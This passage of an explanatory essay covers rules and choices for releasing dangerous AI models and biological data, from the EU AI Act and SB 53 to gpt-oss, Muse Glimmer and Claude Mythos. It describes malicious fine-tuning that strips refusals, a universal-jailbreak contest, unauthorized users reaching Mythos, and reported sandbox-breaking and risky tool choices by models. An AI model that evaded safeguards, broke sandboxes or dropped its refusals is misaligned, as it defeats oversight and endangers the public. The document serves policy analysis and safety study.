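This power can stop a project, but it depends on federal money and was designed for laboratory work. The 2024 policy only recommended oversight of computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The researcher with the binding model trained it on existing measurements and never handled a virus. Her university could have reviewed the project voluntarily, but the policy did not require it. Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposal to restrict biological data according to the danger it poses, would fit her table better.

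On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defines this as certain research that makes infectious agents or toxins more harmful, and does not name computational models. An institution that breaks the resulting grant terms can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years.

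The 120 days ended in early September 2025, and OSTP missed the deadline. The order had not repealed the 2024 policy, so researchers faced both that policy, which was awaiting replacement, and a new suspension that used a different definition. A replacement could change both the definition and how models are treated. Anyone applying for a grant should therefore follow the funding agency's latest notice and ask whether it covers computational work.

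### Laws: many duties to assess, few powers to forbid

The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York apply whether or not a developer takes public money. They mostly require developers to assess risks, disclose what they are doing and protect unreleased model weights. None of them requires a regulator's approval before a developer publishes a model's weights.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement powers. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must document how they built the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. The Act exempts open-weight models under free licences from some of the documentation, but not if they pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such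 a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and adequately secure the model against theft and tampering.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This amounts to a power to forbid a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but if the weights have been published, a recall could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

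Developers can voluntarily use the *code of practice for general-purpose AI*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model. They must also protect the model's weights against outside attackers and insiders until they publish or securely delete them. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release for open-weight models. Mistral reportedly committed to the code. Meta publicly refused to sign it in July 2025, but must still obey the Act.

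California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment by the time they deploy a new model. The state does not set a security standard or decide whether a model may be released. But it can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a promise in the framework not to release a dangerous model has some legal force. The developer can weaken that promise but must publish and explain the change.

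New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the bill closer to California's law.

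| Rule | Assess or disclose | Keep weights secure | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Adequate protection required | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Send a report to the AI Office | Protect against outsiders and insiders | Signatories promise not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
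| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and risk summaries | Describe the protections | None, but fines for breaking one's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Describe the protections | None |
| US export rules | No general duty | A licence for controlled transfers | The government can refuse a licence, but published material is generally exempt |

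The three AI laws would do little to regulate the binding model. It is too small to meet the thresholds in the California and New York laws, and it is not a general-purpose model under the EU's Act because it predicts only one biological property.

### Export rules and the exemption for published material

The US Export Administration Regulations let the government forbid some exports. They require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information to certain countries or people, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant it. Showing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

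In January 2025 the Bureau issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted models whose weights were already public. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Older controls on other technology remained, including those on information needed to develop or produce certain pathogens.

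These controls generally do not apply to published material. Under the regulations, information or software is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it further, for example on an open website. A manuscript or dataset sent to a journal or conference also counts as published if the author intends to make it public upon acceptance. The exceptions include some encryption software, but not AI weights as such.

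If the mutation table for the binding model counts as controlled information about a pathogen, the researcher might need a licence to email it to a colleague abroad but, oddly, not to post it where anyone could download it. If she more cautiously gave the table only to vetted applicants who promised not to share it, it would not count as published, and she might need a licence for each applicant abroad.

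## How do reviewers estimate the harm a release could do?

Labs, funders and legislators mostly want someone to assess a dangerous artefact before its release. Assessors usually estimate the potential harm by considering how much more an attacker could do with the artefact than without it.

### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose an artefact could help attackers do harm *h*, and they can already get a share *s* of that help elsewhere, such as from textbooks or other models. The added harm is then (1 − *s*)*h*. If *h* is 100 and *s* is 0.8, the release adds 20. Reviewers who considered only what the artefact can do would count the full 100, and might refuse to publish something that adds fairly little harm.

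The values of *h* and *s* in the formula differ between attackers, so an average over attackers can hide a large added harm from one of them. In an invented example with three attackers, a novice barely understands the artefact and could do harm of only 5 with it, so the release adds at most 5. A government weapons laboratory could do harm of 100 but already has 95% of the help, so the release adds 5. A trained biologist working alone could also do harm of 100 but can find only 30% of the help elsewhere, so the release adds 70.

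Help with one step of an attack also can't replace help with another. If an attack takes five steps and existing sources explain four of them, *s* looks like 0.8, but the attacker still can't carry out the attack. An artefact that explains the fifth step then adds the whole 100, so reviewers try to test the steps where attackers tend to get stuck.

Reviewers who use the best available model as the baseline can also miss a large increase that builds up over many releases. Suppose that the best available model has a capability of 100, and that ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the best one before it. Each developer's reviewers find that about 95% of the help is already available, and they approve the release. Together, the ten releases raise the available capability by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If a capability of 150 were enough for a small group to cause a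 catastrophe, the ninth release would pass that level, going from about 148 to 155, but its reviewers would find the same 5% increase as the reviewers of the earlier releases.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump. A fixed threshold, such as "High" in OpenAI's framework, helps because it does not change when a competitor publishes something. But once several downloadable models have crossed the threshold, a developer that withholds another one gives up its benefits and prevents little harm.

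### When publication helps defenders more

A release may also help people who defend against attacks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more. For attackers, the factors include whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, like the lone biologist above.

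The same considerations apply to defenders, who may also already know what a paper would teach them. For defence alone, Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication might bring more people to work on a solution, but this doesn't help if no solution exists, and helps only a little if the solution is expensive to distribute. Publication therefore tends to favour defenders when attackers would soon have found out anyway and defenders can fix the problem quickly and cheaply for everyone.

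Flaws in software often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and defending against it means replacing physical locks, one building at a time. Research on making viruses can be worse still, because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine.

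Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness from computer security without checking whether these conditions held. One example is Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own version and that knowledge of an attack helps people prepare for it. But no software update can stop readers from believing a false article. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. They stress that they weigh only security, so a release that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth it for its benefits to science or the economy.

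The framework conflicts with marginal risk over how to count other people's work. Researchers often argue that someone else will soon publish the same result, or that their own paper adds little to the literature. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments and have researchers consider what decision they would want the whole field to make, because every developer in the series of ten releases could truthfully claim to have added only 5%. Yet ignoring what is already public seems too strict, since withholding a model weaker than one anybody can download protects nobody. It is more reasonable to count what people can already download, because no one can take it back, and to disregard what competitors might publish next year.

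For the binding model, the table is again the more worrying file under this framework. Few attackers could make 40,000 laboratory measurements themselves, so most would not get the data any other way. Vaccine makers could use the table, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Vaccine makers would also benefit just as much if the researcher sent them the table privately.

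### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI applied the idea of marginal risk in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves before the release to find out how harmful an attacker could make it, a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*.

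The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train an existing one much further. The team worked with a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models OpenAI was about to publish.

They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities, so the danger depended on what it could do.

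Next, they tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on relevant material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They also tested it on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several connected steps. They skipped AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework, because they thought the model was far below its High threshold.

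Three of the comparison models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, were open-weight and came from Chinese developers, so they indicated what attackers could already download. OpenAI had determined that another, its closed model o3, was below the High threshold, so if the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, it was probably below High as well.

| Test | Human baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
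|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge that papers rarely include | 80% (consensus of experts) | About level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% (a strong expert) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
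| TroubleshootingBench, explaining failed experiments | 12 experts with PhDs | Clearly better than all three | Lower |
| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | Not given | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser | Similar on average |
| Professional hacking puzzles | None | Not compared | Lower |
| Simulated networks | None | Not compared | Both at zero without hints |

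In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. On the long-answer test, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model outscored the experts. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that task.

The cybersecurity training barely helped, and the small gain on professional puzzles was within the margin of error. Many of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly or gave up on promising approaches too early. An attacker could let it try again, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. This might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own machine, but hundreds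 of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to gpt-oss. The team lacked the capacity to retrain the other open-weight models in the same way, so they compared the most dangerous retrained version of gpt-oss with the ordinary versions of the others. Retraining might have improved DeepSeek's model too. When Wallace and colleagues instead tested gpt-oss as released, without a browser, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near its level on most biology tests. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss clearly beat its competitors even without retraining, so the release may have given attackers something new.

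Another result casts doubt on relying on filtering a model's training data. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biological datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do. They write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but that OpenAI also considered possible attacks and the available safeguards. They admit that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a more inventive attacker might have got further.

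### What METR checked, and what it was not asked to check

Before OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it had outside reviewers examine its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, either for drawing out more of the model's dangerous capabilities or for adding tests. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, which went to the researchers and to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, possibly because it treats one as only partly addressed.

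Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the earlier model o3 had not beaten the expert baselines. A model's score on this test could therefore strongly affect whether OpenAI classified the model as High. METR asked for further checks on the test, and OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training material that more closely resembled the test, as METR had suggested.

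METR asked OpenAI what results would make it classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasons behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compares with other models, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also had no mandate to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or harm that arises in stages. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes its own version. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the training.

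METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its review before publication. METR states that these terms did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a passage that compared the published paper with an earlier draft and concerned the undisclosed thresholds. METR's review is good evidence that the tests improved, but citing it as an independent endorsement of the release would be a mistake.

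### Muse Glimmer: ratings inferred from a stronger model

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with about 30 billion weights that can run on a well-equipped home computer. Meta made it by *distilling* Muse Spark, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card published with the files, says that Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and therefore not "Frontier AI" under the company's framework. Meta's preparedness team assessed it anyway, as a precaution.

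The team rated Glimmer "moderate or lower" in all three of Meta's risk areas, but tested it in only one, chemistry and biology. It inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from the fact that Glimmer was broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had been rated moderate or lower in both.

In biology and chemistry, Meta compared Glimmer with two models of similar size and with the much larger Kimi K3. All of them are open-weight.

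| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
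| Errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on every test and was about average for its size, so Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to make new threats possible. This is an argument from marginal risk, and the scores support it. Meta also ran separate tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers and reached the same rating.

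The inferred ratings have weaker support. A model can be weaker overall and still be nearly as good at one thing. Glimmer was 17 points behind Kimi K3 in molecular biology but less than 2 points behind on ProtocolQA. Meta also built Glimmer to use tools and write code, which are useful for hacking. The choice of reference model matters too. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards. It is therefore reassuring if a model is weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, but being weaker than the newer 1.1 would prove very little.

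Meta had also tested Muse Spark as a closed model, whereas anyone can download Glimmer's weights and retrain it. The model card does not mention malicious fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a light form of retraining takes one data-centre graphics processor, and retraining all the weights takes eight. Either is far less than the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker. Meta's conclusion may well be right, given how small Glimmer is, but in two of the three areas it depends on tests of a different model under safer conditions.

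A much larger release followed in October, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* reports that Meta gave it extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without outside guardrails. That should help against people who use the model unmodified. But PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) also advertises software for training the model further, and the gpt-oss tests showed how completely further training can remove refusals. The release also raises the baseline, so the next developer can compare its model with Muse Spark Open and find a smaller marginal risk.

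### Five levels for biological data

Reviewers can test a model directly, but for a dataset they have to predict what a model could learn from it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs), which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
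|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the categories below. This covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How easily viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, how sick they make people, and how they evade immunity or treatment |
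| BDL-4 | What makes variants from families likely to cause human pandemics more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains |

The levels depend on how directly the data links a virus's genes to its effects. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Those genomes belong in BDL-1 because they don't include measurements of what the viruses do. Adding measurements of how well each virus spreads between people would move the collection up to BDL-3 or BDL-4.

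The training table for the binding model contains measurements of this kind, because how well a virus binds to human cells can affect how easily it spreads. If the virus comes from a family likely to cause human pandemics, the table belongs in BDL-4, among the most restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions only during a serious outbreak of that virus, so that researchers could share data quickly.

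Evo 2 also provides some evidence that controlling data works. Without the excluded genomes, it was poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of the proposal's authors later retrained it on sequences from such viruses, and it became better at predicting other sequences of the same kind and which variants of the virus behind COVID-19 would escape immunity. Anyone who obtained the data could therefore reverse at least part of the effect of withholding it. The reduction for gpt-oss had no such visible effect, perhaps because OpenAI only halved the biological text and a language model can learn the same facts from many sources.

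Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. Their main assumption, which may turn out to be wrong, is that a model needs measurements of what viruses do before it can predict the most dangerous properties. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models get good at this, BDL-1 data could give them capabilities that the proposal associates with BDL-4, and the levels would need revising. The proposal also covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict the many virus genomes that are already public.

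### Later tools and combinations

Each of these assessments describes an artefact as it was when tested, with the tools the testers gave it. In the gpt-oss tests, a web browser alone made a substantial difference to the biology results. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic software around the model, and they cite earlier work in which systems that divide a task among several AI agents did better. Once the weights are published, anyone can add such software.

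A model may also try to do things it can't do yet. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes a test with 5,874 scenarios in which models choose between tools under pressures such as limited resources. The models often chose high-risk tools they couldn't operate, though Meta's Muse Spark did so less than other leading models. A test of capability alone would pass a model that chooses such tools, because its attempts fail, but they could succeed once someone connects the model to better tools.

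Baselines also change quickly, sometimes during the review. The SecureBio comparison does not include Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking because they came out after SecureBio finished its analysis.

Combinations of releases are even harder to assess, because no single review covers them. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release biological models more safely if access to the data needed to retrain them for harm were controlled. If so, a model's safety can depend on what someone else later decides to release. Suppose a lab publishes a protein model after confirming that it knows little about human viruses. Two years later, a university publishes a table like the one behind the binding model. The lab's assessment was correct at the time, and the university's reviewers may find nothing alarming in a table of numbers, but an attacker can download both and train the model on the table.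 The lab could not have known that the table would exist, but the university's reviewers could have checked which public models their data would improve.

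## What can a lab choose between full release and secrecy?

When reviewers are unsure about releasing an artefact, they have several options besides publishing it in full or keeping it secret. These options differ in how far the lab can reverse its decision later and in whom it has to trust.

| Choice | What goes out | Can the lab undo it? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first | It can cancel later stages but not recall earlier ones | The lab, until someone else builds an equivalent |
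| Gated access to weights or data | Copies, for approved applicants | It can turn away new applicants, but old copies remain | The recipients, under a contract |
| Hosted service | Answers, while the weights stay with the lab | Yes, though users keep the answers | The lab, through its own servers |
| Vetted access to a hosted service | Answers with fewer restrictions, for checked users | Yes, user by user | The lab, with the help of each user's security |
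| Redaction | A paper without its most dangerous details | It can add the details later but not remove them | The authors and the publisher |
| Delay | Nothing yet, except to people preparing defences | Yes, until publication | Everyone who knows, by keeping quiet |

### Staged release: GPT-2

In a *staged release*, a lab publishes an artefact in steps and watches for misuse between steps. The best-known example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It could continue almost any opening sentence with a page of plausible text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news.

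OpenAI had trained four versions and at first published only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and let selected research groups study the larger versions.

Meanwhile, other people were building the model themselves. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest version and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model of the same size. They had adapted the public code of Grover, the fake-news model, and estimated that the training took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For about the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could download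 a similar one.

By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Readers in a survey rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

These findings don't show whether staging helped, since it may have prevented the harm or the harm may never have been likely. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* calls the original concern overblown. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought staging did little good because others could easily replicate the work. She added that it might still set a precedent.

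Staging also works only if misuse shows up between the stages. Large amounts of machine-written spam might appear within weeks, but someone using the binding model's training table to make a virus would need much longer, so a three-month pause would reveal nothing. The table is also hard to divide into stages, because a few rows about the worst mutations account for most of the danger.

### Gated access to weights: LLaMA

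*Gated access* means giving an artefact only to applicants whom the lab has checked or who have accepted its conditions. Meta tried this with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, announced on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence, and Meta judged each application individually.

About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those on people's computers. It kept taking applications, although by then they served mainly people who wanted to stay within the licence. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

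When a lab shares research only with approved recipients, a leak becomes more likely as their number grows, even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of passing on a copy, whether deliberately or through poor security, and these chances are independent. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). With 300, it is about 95%. A lab can lower each recipient's chance of leaking by checking applicants more carefully, but to serve a whole field of research it also has to approve more of them.

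### Redaction and a gate for dangerous data

Restricting access to research is easier to justify when few people need the restricted material. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on the software that DNA synthesis companies use to recognise orders for dangerous genes. The team had used AI protein-design tools to rewrite toxins and other harmful proteins. The rewritten versions had different sequences, and the software missed many of them. Some might still work, because the tools predicted that their structures would be similar to the originals.

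The team delayed publication while it worked confidentially with synthesis companies and software makers on a fix. The fixed software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team then published a redacted paper that explained the weakness and the fix but left out the sequences and some of the code.

The missing material is available through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS keeps it in tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that requires confidentiality, among other terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system. Under the arrangement, the restrictions can be lifted once the material is no longer sensitive.

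Redaction is weak against a skilled reader, who may be able to fill the gap. Anyone who learns that protein-design tools can defeat the screening could try the same tools. Repairing the screening probably protects more people than the redaction does, because the repair still works against someone who has rediscovered the missing details. If no repair had been possible, the paper would have been much harder to justify, even without the sequences.

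The researcher with the binding model could similarly share her table only with approved applicants, since the vaccine makers who need it are few and easy to identify. But every approved applicant would hold a copy, and she would depend on all of them to keep it secure. She could also leave the four-sentence note out of her paper.

### Use without the weights

A *hosted service* avoids this problem. Users send requests to the lab's servers and receive answers, while the weights stay on those servers. The lab can record requests, refuse some, improve its safeguards and switch the service off. According to The Decoder, the industry mostly settled on this kind of approach after GPT-2, testing and securing models before release instead of withholding them. OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted service, although Meta published its models' weights.

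However, answers can leak a lot of information. A competitor can collect enough of them to distil the model, as Meta distilled its own Muse Spark into Muse Glimmer. Suppose the researcher puts the binding model on a website that scores one mutation at a time. A visitor could enter every possible mutation and rebuild much of her table. She could limit requests per account, but she would also need to detect when one person uses several accounts.

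Under *vetted access*, the lab blocks dangerous requests from most users but answers them for users it has approved. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, this way. In cybersecurity, it planned to release its Astra model broadly while initially reserving the strongest capabilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Unlike the researchers who received LLaMA, these users never hold the weights, so the lab can cut off any of them without their cooperation.

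### Claude Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

Anthropic combined a hosted service, vetting and delay when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test on Firefox browser flaws, Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, produced 2 working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

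In the model's system card, which describes its tests and abilities, Anthropic gave this jump in capability as its reason for not making the model generally available, Gizmodo reported. But Anthropic's Logan Graham said the company had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Anthropic gave access to participants in Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

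The strategy depends on how quickly people can patch software, because a head start helps only with the flaws they repair before it ends. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and repairing them as the new bottleneck.

A few members of a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak at another company (Fortune, 2026). They reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. The weights had not leaked, so Anthropic could still cut the group off once it knew about them. But the group still had access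 two weeks later, according to the Bloomberg report, so the ability to withdraw access helps little until a lab notices the intruder.

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would give access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, once they met its security requirements. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*.

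### How the public got a related model

Access stayed this narrow for nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that both are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called *classifiers* look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When they find one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use.

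Anthropic blocked most biology questions because it was no longer confident that it could block only the most dangerous ones. Part of the evidence came from a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do this. The binding model does a quite similar task. If general-purpose models can do such work, a lab that withholds one specialised model protects less than it might think.

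The timing of the release was odd because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it described its own as robust enough. It could cite an external contest of more than 1,000 hours in which nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that lets a user work as if there were no safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic may simply have been cautious in the earlier statement, and outsiders cannot tell what changed.

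Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. This is an argument from marginal risk, but only Anthropic's side is public because the directive gave no details. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned the next day.

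No government could have cut off access to gpt-oss or LLaMA in this way. Because this model was hosted, the government could order the company to restrict it. The company complied even though it disagreed, and users lost access because of an order they had no part in. Around the same time, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

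Access has since widened through narrower tools. In August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws (announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Customers can benefit from the model's skill without being able to prompt it.

Anthropic released the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division. Organisations can apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Seven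 months after the first announcement, the public can use a successor of the withheld model for most purposes, but still not for writing attacks.

### The case for withholding

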